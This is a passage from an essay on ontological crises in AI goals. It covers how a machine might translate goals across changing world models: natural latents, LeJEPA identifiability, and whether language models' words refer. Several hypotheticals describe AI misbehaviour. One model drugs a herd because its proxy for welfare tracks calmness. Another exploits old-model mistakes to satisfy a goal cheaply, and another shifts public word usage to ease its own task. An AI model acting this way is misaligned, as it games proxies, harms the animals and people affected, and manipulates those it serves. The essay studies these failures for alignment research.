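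This is close to the instruction that Kitcher's account suggested for the engineers, which was to keep the gas but drop their theory of it if the theory proved wrong. But Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have discovered what "heat" referred to. A being that no longer values warmth and a being that values moving particles are both consistent, and neither has a reason to become the other. Rescue is advice for people who haven't yet settled into either state, so it resembles Papineau's view that someone has to decide how to use the word. If people had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, they would have two candidates, like Field's two masses, and might need to think again about why they valued either.

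It is also unclear how far back to go. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology helped to produce the belief that slavery is wrong, so if we discarded every value that people reached through a factual mistake, we might lose some of our best ones. The difficulty is more basic for a machine, which has no feelings from before the phlogiston theory to return to, so it can go back only as far as the engineers' records allow.

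In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai (2012) suggests that people mostly avoid translating their values. He describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. When a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, its utility function can't handle the new input, and the robot crashes. People who learn physics keep their everyday model, in which the basic things are themselves, other people and inanimate objects. They still value things in those terms and use physics only when they need a better prediction.

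Engineers could deliberately build a machine to evaluate everything in its original ontology. The machine of 1780 would use modern chemistry to predict that a candle will burn brightly in a certain jar, then pass that prediction to its old model, which would infer that the jar holds dephlogisticated air. A commenter on Dai's post argued that goals in the old model were about the real world all along, because the process that turns the world into the model, followed by the process that turns the model into a value, is a function from the real world to values.

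In effect this is U(φ(x)) again, with the machine's old way of interpreting evidence as φ. It is the only proposal here that doesn't require the machine to find phlogiston, or anything like it, in its new model. But it also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the old model's only evidence is the candle test, a jar of nitrous oxide counts as full of dephlogisticated air. With only the old chemistry, the machine would rarely have met such cases, but with modern chemistry it could look for the one that is easiest to produce. Dai has a related worry about people, that our everyday model may give no answer in a future where someone has many copies of themselves or where minds merge. He thinks there may be no principled translation.

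Another commenter observed that a part of one's ontology that isn't real poses a harder problem than one that merely isn't fundamental. Heat and diamonds pose the easier problem, since both exist and consist of something else. So do most of the examples from this period, but phlogiston and Mesmer's fluid pose the harder one because they don't exist.

### Pärnpuu's sorting of the cases

In his 2016 master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu argues that people had been treating several problems as one. He distinguishes three degrees of difficulty among cases where a new model describes the same things in more detail.

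- The easiest cases have a *bridge law*, a statement that links each old term to a new one. Heat is an example. This is the outcome that Lewis described for hormones, where the agent can deduce what its goal term refers to.
- In cases of *multiple realizability*, several different arrangements in the new model correspond to one old term. People and chimpanzees can both be in pain although their brains differ, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. More observation may help, but the agent may also need to understand the theories involved.
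- The hardest cases are those that Feyerabend called incommensurable. Pärnpuu's example is the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's, including the change in "mass". He thinks that neither logic nor further data would be enough, and that the agent would need some real understanding of both theories.

Sorting the cases is useful, but "mass" seems to be misclassified. Physicists can state exactly how rest mass and relativistic mass are related, but the machine has no reason to choose one over the other.

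Pärnpuu treats terms that refer to nothing separately, under the name "warrantless goals". He imagines medieval engineers who believe that witches cause disease and build a machine to eradicate witches. They measure its success by how much disease remains. Eventually the machine finds that killing witches has no effect on disease. Pärnpuu can't see how it would get from there to bacteria, and suggests that the solution may lie with incommensurable theories. But this machine is better off than he allows, because its engineers gave it a measure that doesn't mention witches, and it can use that measure to look for the real causes. If they had told it only to find witches, it would have no such measure to use.

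Pärnpuu also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking, by danger, of what an ontological crisis might do to an AI. Armstrong saw no danger in an AI that can no longer make sense of the world, like Dai's crashed robot. He gave the highest danger rating to a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the AI's utility function, because people would find it difficult to detect. By that standard, the machine's goal about mass is more worrying than its goal about phlogiston, because the program for the mass goal keeps running without an error.

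## When a concept must carry over: natural latents and learned representations, 2020 to 2026

De Blanc's method finds a translation between any two models, even when the old goal term has no counterpart in the new one. The AI researcher John Wentworth later looked for conditions under which a counterpart must exist. He started from human goals. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. If a genocide is taking place in one world but the pictures don't show it, the person will rank the two worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without it.

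People care about *latent variables*, which they infer rather than observe directly. The pointers problem is how to direct an AI at such a variable when the AI's model of the world differs from theirs and may contain nothing that corresponds to the variable. The imagined machine of 1780 had this problem from the start, because its engineers saw candles and mice and inferred how much phlogiston a jar of air contained.

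### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their models assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, but may explain the observations with quite different latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. This would be the kind of indeterminacy that Quine described. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers.

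The answer depends on two properties.

- A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ, which means that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
- A latent is *redundant* if each part alone is enough to determine it. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small, well-separated regions. We can calculate the temperature precisely from either region. A cubic millimetre of helium at 0 °C and ordinary pressure contains about 27 quadrillion atoms, and their total energy fixes the temperature to within about five parts in a billion. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region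 from the details of the other, because collisions have scrambled any other connection between them.

| Latent variable | Mediates between the regions? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity of every atom in both regions | yes | no |
| Whether the temperature is above 20 °C | no | very nearly |
| The temperature | very nearly | very nearly |

The full list of positions and velocities contains far more than can be learned from one region. If we know only that the gas is above 20 °C, the regions are still correlated, because a hot sample from one is a reason to expect a hot sample from the other.

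### Why a natural latent must carry over

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, that they divide the observations into the same two parts, and that each agent's latent mediates between those parts. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half follows from a more general result, that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Informally, everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through the mediator, and that includes any redundant variable. The proof holds Bob's mediator at one value, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But Alice's redundant latent can be computed from either, and the two answers always match. If the latent takes some value with probability p, then the probability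 that both computations give that value is p, because they always match, and also p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Once Bob's latent is fixed, Alice's is therefore fixed too.

For the "only if" half, we need to show that if the guarantee holds for every possible Bob, Alice's latent must be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. One possible Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ mediates, since once we know X₁, nothing about it remains uncertain that could be correlated with X₂. The guarantee makes Alice's latent a function of this Bob's latent, so it is a function of X₁. Another possible Bob uses X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂.

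If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other. They may still use different labels, as when one person measures temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the mediation condition fails by ε₁ bits and the redundancy condition by ε₂, the mediator leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

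In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority. The exceptions come mostly from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. These are about 6% of the possible coins, and their majority is close to a toss-up, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. An exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the first batch's majority by at most 0.12 bits on average. The actual figure is about 0.04.

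### One agent with two theories

We can read Alice as the machine before a change of theory and Bob as the same machine afterwards. Suppose the engineers gave it the goal of keeping a chamber warm, defined in terms of caloric. In the old model, a thermometer responds to the free caloric around it, and the free caloric spreads until it is equally concentrated everywhere. Let X₁ and X₂ be what happens in two corners of the chamber after the caloric has settled. The concentration of free caloric is then a natural latent, because it can be inferred from either corner and accounts for everything the corners have in common.

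The machine goes on to learn that heat is the motion of molecules. The new theory predicts the same readings in the two corners, and its latents explain why the readings agree. By the theorem, there must be a function g that takes the new latent to the old one:

concentration of free caloric = g(state of molecular motion)

If the old utility function was U, the new one is U(g(new state)). Unlike de Blanc's map, g is exact, and the machine can construct it. For any state in the new theory, the machine predicts what a thermometer in one corner would read, then applies the old rule f₁ to get from that reading to caloric. It has to keep f₁ but can delete the rest of the caloric theory.

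Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't matter that their theories make different predictions about boring a cannon. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check which of their concepts are likely to survive into theories nobody has thought of yet. Engineers could check a goal term in the same way before writing it into a machine. They would look for two parts of the world that both reveal the variable and have nothing else in common, as they could have done for warmth in 1780.

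This meets a requirement that most philosophical accounts of reference did not, because when the machine changes its theory, it has access to the facts that settle the translation. But the theorem is about information, not reference. It implies that the new model can reproduce every distinction the old goal depended on, even though caloric does not exist.

### When the old variable was like phlogiston

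The same reasoning can apply to phlogiston. Suppose the machine has encountered only three gases and tests two samples from each jar, one with a candle and the other with a mouse.

| Gas | Candle | Mouse | Old latent: phlogiston in the air | New latent: share of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas from heated calx | burns brightly | lives longest | almost none | nearly 100% |
| Common air | burns normally | lives a normal time | some | about 21% |
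| Nitrogen | goes out | soon dies | saturated | 0% |

Either test reveals the amount of phlogiston. If we ignore small differences between candles and between mice, the amount also explains everything the tests have in common. So it is a natural latent for these gases, and any later theory that explains the tests must contain something that determines that amount. In modern chemistry this is the share of oxygen, and the machine keeps heating calx.

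But the translation depends on where the old variable occurs. The old chemists also spoke of the phlogiston in a log, which they could judge from how long the log burned and how much it warmed a room. That variable corresponds to the amount of fuel in the log, while the one for a jar of air corresponds to the share of oxygen in the jar. These two quantities are unrelated, and nothing in the new model corresponds to a substance that passes from the log to the air. If the engineers had asked the machine to collect in a flask the phlogiston from a burning log, the translated goal would be to remove the oxygen from the flask. The machine could do that without lighting the log. On Kitcher's account, some uses of "phlogiston" would refer to nothing, which could alert the machine to the problem, but the translation gives no such warning.

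The machine does get a warning when it encounters nitrous oxide, because the candle test indicates almost no phlogiston and the mouse test indicates a lot. The variable is no longer redundant, so the theorem no longer guarantees a translation. The machine could treat this as a reason to ask which test the engineers cared about.

Mesmer's magnetic fluid fails the conditions from the start. No observation shows whether a tub is charged, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the charge has a counterpart, though de Blanc's map supplied one.

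### When no natural latent exists

Many ordinary variables fail the test too, so a missing guarantee doesn't show that a term refers to nothing. Suppose two signs of illness each occur in half of all patients, and 90% of patients have both or neither. If we use the first sign as the latent, it mediates exactly, but someone who sees only the second sign still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A latent that never varies is trivially redundant, but it leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. No exact natural latent exists here, because no function of one sign always equals a function of the other unless both functions are constant.

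A doctor who explains two signs by a single hidden disease can't assume that later doctors will still believe in that disease. They may find that one sign causes the other, or that several conditions produce both. "Health" and "welfare" summarize many loosely related signs, so they may be less likely to carry over than "temperature", even though people who write goals for machines probably care more about health than about temperature.

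The condition that the two theories make the same predictions causes a different problem for mass. If X₁ and X₂ concern only slow bodies, the old and new theories agree closely enough, and the machine can recover the old value of "mass" from its new model. But the recovered function is defined only for slow bodies. Rest mass and relativistic mass both extend it to fast ones, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. If we include fast bodies in X₁ and X₂, the theories make different predictions and the theorem no longer applies. In Rivat's terms, the guarantee covers only the range in which the old theory was accurate.

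*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that theories with nearly the same predictions can have very different natural latents. In its example, a million random bits go into a communication channel and a million bits come out. If the channel works, the output is a copy of the input, and the natural latent is the whole message. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is empty because there is nothing to explain. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each gives the other view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

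Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure and the one de Blanc also used, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. A little evidence would move Bob from one view to the other. If he compared the first 50 bits of the input and output and they all matched, he would think it as likely as not that the channel had worked. Ten more matches would make him 99.9% sure that it had.

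A reader of the post asked whether this is a fault, since a short but decisive experiment should be able to change how scientists describe a system. That seems right for science, but it is a problem for an agent whose goal depends on the old latent. The post also describes a partial fix, which builds each agent's latent by resampling every observed variable given the others. In the example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. The known bound for the general case gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

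A machine could reduce the danger by keeping both theories, each with its own latents and a probability. This would preserve the link between each version of its goal and the theory it belonged to. The machine would still need a rule for what to do as one theory became more probable.

### Does the world supply natural latents?

The theorem applies only where natural latents exist. Wentworth also proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which claims that they are common. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay, describes the hypothesis as the view that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that replaced its theory of physics would usually keep the concepts people had used to state its goal, or equivalent ones.

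Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited memory has a reason to store it and drop the rest. It is also the largest variable that can be learned from either part alone, so a system that can't rely on any single sensor has a reason to track it. They also note that young children learn a new word from a handful of examples. Children couldn't do this if they had to choose among everything the word could mean, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing it. Lewis's eligible properties were meant to narrow the candidates in a similar way, but he relied on fundamental physics to pick out those properties, whereas a natural latent can be found from statistics.

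Critics reply that even for the gas, the best example of a natural latent, the description depends on human choices. To define the entropy of a classical gas, physicists divide its possible states into small cells and count them, but classical mechanics does not fix the size of a cell. Temperature also has no single physical basis. In helium it depends on how fast the atoms move, but a box of pure radiation has a temperature too, even though it contains no atoms.

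These objections are weaker than they look. Halving the size of the cells adds a constant to the entropy of a fixed amount of gas, but physicists calculate temperature from how entropy changes with energy, so the constant doesn't affect the temperature. And if a hot box contains both helium and radiation, we can find the temperature by examining either one. This is redundancy, which requires only that both give the same temperature, whatever they are made of.

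The best reply is that chaos largely determines which quantities any observer can use for prediction. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* describes a gas as billiard balls in a box, each with a position given to infinitely many decimal places. With every collision, later digits begin to affect the large-scale motion, so an observer who knows only the first ten soon can't predict where any ball will be. Only quantities that the collisions don't change, such as the total energy and the number of balls, remain useful for prediction. Observers with quite different interests would still have to use those quantities.

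A stronger objection concerns the boundaries between theories. When physicists recover Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, they let the speed of light go to infinity, and the structure of space and time changes abruptly in the limit. The wave theory of light approaches the ray theory as the wavelength becomes very short, but neither is adequate by itself at the bright edges where rays bunch together, such as the curve of light in a coffee cup. So physics may be a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts for its own scale. The theorem requires only agreement about two sets of observations, not a smooth limit. But it gives no guarantee at the boundaries, where the old predictions fail, and a capable machine could have reasons to operate there.

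Critics also argue that AI systems converge on human concepts because they learn from human photographs and writing, made with instruments that suit human senses. A system trained only on protein folding data might develop concepts with no human counterpart. The theorem is consistent with this, since a variable is natural relative to particular observations, so agents that observe different things may have different natural latents. An AI trained on human data might then converge on human concepts only as long as its training data stays human. The objection matters less for a single machine that revises its theory but keeps its old sensors, because it still has to explain the old observations.

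### Measuring convergence between trained models

Huh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared the internal representations of many neural networks by checking whether the networks treated the same items as neighbours, for example whether two networks both placed a picture of a harbour close to pictures of boats. The more capable image models resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. When the researchers gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to image models, the better language models also resembled the image models more. They concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

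The trend was clear, but agreement between language and image models was low, reaching only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours match. This kind of comparison also can't show what the networks are converging on. Two models could agree because both have learned the structure of the world, or because people both took the photographs and wrote the captions.

Testing a model is more informative when the researchers know the right answer. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the orbits well. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. This formula differed from Newton's law, in which force falls with the square of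 the distance, and it changed with the sample of solar systems used.

An agent can predict an orbit without any concept of force. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and a few numbers for an ellipse's size, shape, orientation and timing are enough to predict where the planet will be. Any stretch of the orbit reveals those numbers, so they are close to being a natural latent. They also determine the planet's acceleration at every point. The agent's model could therefore contain the information needed for Newton's account but fail to use it in a new task. The natural latents theorem guarantees only that there is a function from one latent to the other. A network may not have learned to compute that function, and engineers who want to attach a goal to "force" would then have to find it themselves.

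### When LeJEPA recovers the true variables

In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that the LeJEPA training method recovers a world's latent variables under certain conditions. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar outputs for pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. It also requires the outputs as a whole to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because otherwise the network could give every frame the same output.

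The theorem assumes that the world has n independent latent variables, each with a Gaussian distribution. Between one frame and the next, each variable z changes to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the frames. Some unknown process then turns the variables into an image and may scramble them thoroughly. Klindt and colleagues show that the best possible network undoes the scrambling, except that it may rotate or reflect the variables.

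The proof divides each output into a part that is linear in the true variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one frame to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the outputs for the two frames less alike, so the network does best if its outputs are purely linear. Conversely, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only those with Gaussian latents guarantee this kind of recovery.

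Klindt and colleagues tested the result with between 2 and 1,024 latent variables. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true variables that a linear formula can recover from the network's outputs. R² stayed above 0.999 throughout for both LeJEPA and a related method called VICReg. A third method, InfoNCE, scored 0.95 with two variables but 0.72 with 1,024. So under ideal conditions, two different training methods both recovered the true variables.

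They also trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² reached 0.95. When the images came from 10,000 runs in which the arm was pursuing goals, the overall R² never exceeded about 0.5, although the network sometimes recovered one joint much better than the other. The goal-directed data broke several of the theorem's assumptions, so this comparison doesn't show which one mattered. In a separate experiment that varied only the shape of the distribution, recovery was best when it was Gaussian.

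Even perfect recovery leaves a problem for a goal that depends on one variable. Suppose a machine's true latents are the temperature and pressure of a chamber, on standardized scales, and its network learns them rotated by 45 degrees. The first output is then proportional to temperature plus pressure. If the machine's goal were "keep the first output low", it would reduce whichever of the two was easier to reduce. Retraining the network might produce a different rotation, and the same goal would then have a different effect. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the learned variables works as well as planning in the true ones when rotating the state leaves the costs unchanged, as when the cost is the distance to a target that rotates with it. The goal "keep the temperature low" does not meet this condition, so someone has to find the direction in the learned variables that corresponds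 to temperature.

The theorem also assumes that the network has exactly as many outputs as the world has latent variables. If it has fewer, the theorem doesn't determine which variables the network keeps. The number of latent variables is usually unknown in advance, and a machine's theory often changes because the world turns out to have more variables than the theory included.

The robot arm also suggests that a machine learning while it works can end up with poor data for working out which variable it was supposed to control. Klindt and colleagues recommend gathering data by something close to a random walk, because a system that pursues a goal encounters only a narrow range of states. If a machine has spent years successfully heating calx and filling jars, its data will cover thousands of jars of nearly pure oxygen and few of anything else.

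## Can a language model inherit the referents of human words?

Engineers no longer have to write a goal as a formula over a world model. They can tell a language model, a network trained to predict text, to "look after the welfare of the animals on this farm" and leave it to work out the rest. On the causal-historical theory, people borrow a word's referent from earlier speakers. If a language model can do the same, the theory suggests that "welfare" in its plans refers to whatever people use the word to refer to, even after the model's account of animals changes.

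### Ants, a logic student and a credit score

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt a contrast from Putnam. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke knows of Peano only from a one-line article containing this mistake, but he still refers to Peano, just as a speaker who is wrong about Columbus still refers to Columbus.

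Suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Sceptics say it is like the ants, because it has only ever had strings of symbols, and the shape of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke had only a string too. People wrote the strings in a training set, using words whose histories already fixed what they referred to, whether or not a reader can trace those histories. So we should ask whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen take the ordinary way it converses as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

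When a person types an instruction, the words in it get their referents from that person, whether or not this argument is correct. The argument matters for the copies of those words that the model writes into its own plans and notes.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already defended a similar conclusion. In their example, a network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes that number a judgment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever think the answer isn't in the network's 150,000 or so connections, just as a banknote's value isn't in its threads. They look instead to the system's relations with people and its surroundings, such as its training on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

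Cappelen and Dever don't think Kripke's theory applies to SmartCredit as it stands, because the system never points at a sample and never intends to use a word as others do. They therefore look for more abstract versions of naming and borrowing that a machine could satisfy. To choose among these versions, they adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex, who thinks he can read character from faces, looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about her personality. They are all false of Bea but happen to be true of Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand. If we interpreted Alex to make most of his beliefs true, his "she" would refer to Ceres. Williamson would have us credit him with as much knowledge as possible. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him, so "she" refers to Bea. Cappelen and Dever apply the principle to our knowledge instead of the machine's, and assign its outputs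 the contents from which we can learn the most.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theory may fit language models without such changes. The two approaches could assign different referents to a goal term. Suppose the farm model's reports on "welfare" track how much the animals eat. If the model borrowed the word, its reports are about welfare and are often wrong. On Cappelen and Dever's principle, one could argue that the reports are about appetite, since that is what a farmer could learn from them.

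### What the sceptics want added

One possible objection is that Luke refers to Peano only because he intends to, and a model can't intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, or Luke would be referring to Gödel. More plausibly, he needs an implicit intention to use the word as his community does, which a small child might have. They leave open whether language models have even that. They also describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates through a screen of text. If he learned to converse, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that someone isolated from the world can still refer, but it doesn't show that a model can have intentions, because Izzy is human and nobody doubts that he has them.

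Other sceptics demand *grounding*, a connection to the world that doesn't depend on a human interpreter. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who would find each symbol defined only by more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same difficulty for neural networks, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They borrow Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's example of an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. The octopus sends the signal for "coconut" at the right moments without knowing anything about coconuts.

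Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the octopus needs eyes on dry land. They imagine a network that learns from complete recordings of everything that millions of people saw, heard and did. Its data would be far richer than a language model's, but it too would be learning from records of other people's contact with the world. In their view, a representation refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through a history of learning or selection. The requirement of a function allows for error. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken, whereas a state with the function of indicating fire is mistaken if it occurs when there is no fire.

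They argue that language models can meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it. They rely mainly on fine-tuning for the second condition, the further training that rewards a model for helpful and accurate answers. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model produce true statements about uranium, it has acquired the function of carrying information about uranium.

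The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), rests on the same two conditions. In a blog post about it, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. For example, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track positions on the board. They also point to newer systems that learn from images and robot movements together, so training keeps the states that help a robot succeed.

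A commenter on the post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more elaborate causes don't change this. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can refer, and they deny that this amounts to understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, disputes even the narrower claim. He holds that organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but can't create it. He would need to explain how people can refer to uranium when they have only read about it. He could reply that readers, unlike a model, already have their own connections to the world.

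*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different doubt by asking whether the models could be just as successful without referential grounding. If they could, a model's fluent talk about welfare would be poor evidence that anything inside it tracks welfare.

### Two routes to Peano's grave

Suppose someone asks Luke to lay flowers on Peano's grave, and Luke wrongly believes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If he searches burial records for the name, he will go to Italy, but if he looks up who proved the theorem, he will go to Gödel's grave in Princeton. His word "Peano" refers to Peano in both cases, and where he takes the flowers depends on which information he acts on.

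The farm model could be in Luke's position. It uses "welfare" with its public referent, but its choices may depend on an internal representation that responds to how calm the animals look on camera. On every farm in its training data, the animals that looked calm may also have been faring well. If the model then gains access to sedatives, it could write "sedation improves welfare" in its plan. The causal-historical theory implies that this sentence is about welfare, and therefore false, but the model would still drug the herd.

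Coelho Mollo and Millière's account allows for such a mismatch, because training may select states because they track whatever earns a reward. They suggest that a model's representations may have partly or wholly "alien" contents that match no human concept. They also ask which part of a system has the content when developers combine a language model with memory, tools and planning modules. In such a system, one part could write the word "welfare" while another chose the action.

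Cappelen and Dever describe how a program's label could stay the same while what it detects changes. A bank trains a program to spot loans that will default, then retrains it to minimize the money lost. The first version might approve one $100,000 loan that goes bad and make no other mistakes, while the second rejects that loan but approves four bad loans of $1,000 each. The second version makes four mistakes about default instead of one, but cuts the loss from $100,000 to $4,000. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it may have become a detector of *costly* default, in which case its four approvals were not mistakes.

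In their story, the programmer then uses the bank's overall financial health as feedback. Profits rise, but nobody can say what criterion the program uses. The answer "loans that improve the bank's finances" doesn't tell us, because a human adviser who gave it would be explaining why he had adopted his rule without saying what the rule was. Likewise, if the farm model's trainers rewarded it for good welfare, we know why it has its internal standard, but we still don't know what the standard is.

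### An altruist asks about souls

So far, the community's word has had a referent for the model to borrow. Suppose instead that there are no souls, and that an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat asks a visitor from the present whether animals have them. On a strict description theory, the true answer is "no", and the altruist decides to eat meat.

The visitor could instead say "yes", treating the question as a clumsy way of asking whether animals can suffer. That would probably lead the altruist to the decision he would want to make, but he might also conclude that his dog will face judgment after death. A full explanation of why "soul" is the wrong word would avoid both errors, if he listened to all of it. Or the visitor could redirect the question by saying that animals feel pain much as the altruist does, which tells him what he needs to know to decide on tonight's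 dinner without implying that souls exist.

Redirection seems the best choice for a single question, but it relies on the visitor's guess at what the altruist cares about and on the visitor's own vocabulary. "Suffering" and "moral status" may look as confused to people in later centuries as "soul" does to us.

Following the word in a standing instruction, such as "serve me nothing that had a soul", is even harder. A model could defer to the authorities of the time, but they disagreed. Many theologians taught that animals have no immortal soul, which would permit beef. Followers of Aristotle held that even plants have a simple soul, which would rule out cabbage. If the model redirects the instruction toward suffering, it can serve cabbage but has to guess whether oysters suffer.

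A language model has one advantage over the imagined machine of 1780. It was trained on what people wrote about souls, so it can reason with the concept without assuming that souls exist, as it can with vampires. It may therefore predict quite well what the altruist would say about oysters, but the prediction would be about the altruist, and "soul" would still refer to nothing.

### Deferring to a community that changes its mind

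Most people rely on experts to say what counts as gold. Engineers could build similar *deference* into a model's goal by stipulating that "welfare" means whatever the word refers to in the community's use. The model would then have a reason to consult others and to doubt its own standard.

They would have to say which speech community they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many, because its training text comes from many, and that this could make its words less determinate than ours. For example, farmers may judge animal welfare by growth and health, while campaigners ask whether the animals can roam.

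A community can also change what its word refers to. Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, asks whether people can do this deliberately if reference depends on causes outside their minds. He imagines Mary moving from Earth to Twin Earth in 1750. She is wrong when she first sees a lake of XYZ and calls it "water", but after a lifetime of drinking it, bathing in it and talking about it with other settlers, she is right to call it that, even though she has never noticed any difference.

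Koch explains this with theories by Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt. On Evans's theory, a name refers to the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. As more of Mary's information comes from XYZ, the reference of her word gradually shifts, and on Devitt's theory it refers partly to each liquid along the way. If the settlers discovered the difference, they could decide to use "water" for XYZ from then on, but their decision wouldn't take effect at once. Mary could hardly make the change alone, because she would keep getting information about H2O from her neighbours' usage. Koch concludes that speakers have *collective long-range control* over meaning. They can change it if enough of them act over a long enough time, as with efforts to limit climate change. Cappelen had argued in 2018 that the process is too messy for anyone to control.

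A goal that defers to a community's usage therefore needs to specify the date of that usage. Suppose the settlers' first instruction to a machine was "keep this tank full of water". If "water" keeps the referent it had on that day, the machine must eventually import H2O from Earth. If the word follows current usage, the machine can use the lake. A fixed date stops the goal from changing as usage drifts, but it also prevents people from deliberately improving the term.

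Following current usage is riskier when the machine writes a great deal. Mary can't change what the word refers to because she supplies so few of the sentences her community hears, but a model that writes for millions of people supplies many more. Cappelen and Dever add that if experts help to fix what words mean, artificial experts could do so too. A model with the goal of promoting "welfare, as people now use the word" might then make its task easier by the way it writes about welfare, without having to persuade anyone by argument.

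### When the model learns first

A model may also revise its theory before the community does. Suppose its goal is to store gold, and it discovers that some bars in the vault are an unknown metal that every living expert accepts as gold. On Kripke's account, "gold" never applied to those bars. A model that defers to the word's referent should therefore remove them, even though deferring to the experts' verdict would mean keeping them. Removing them overrules every expert, which is reasonable only if the model's chemistry is right. The model could instead report its evidence and wait for the experts to check it, since a delay does little harm when the goal concerns metal bars.

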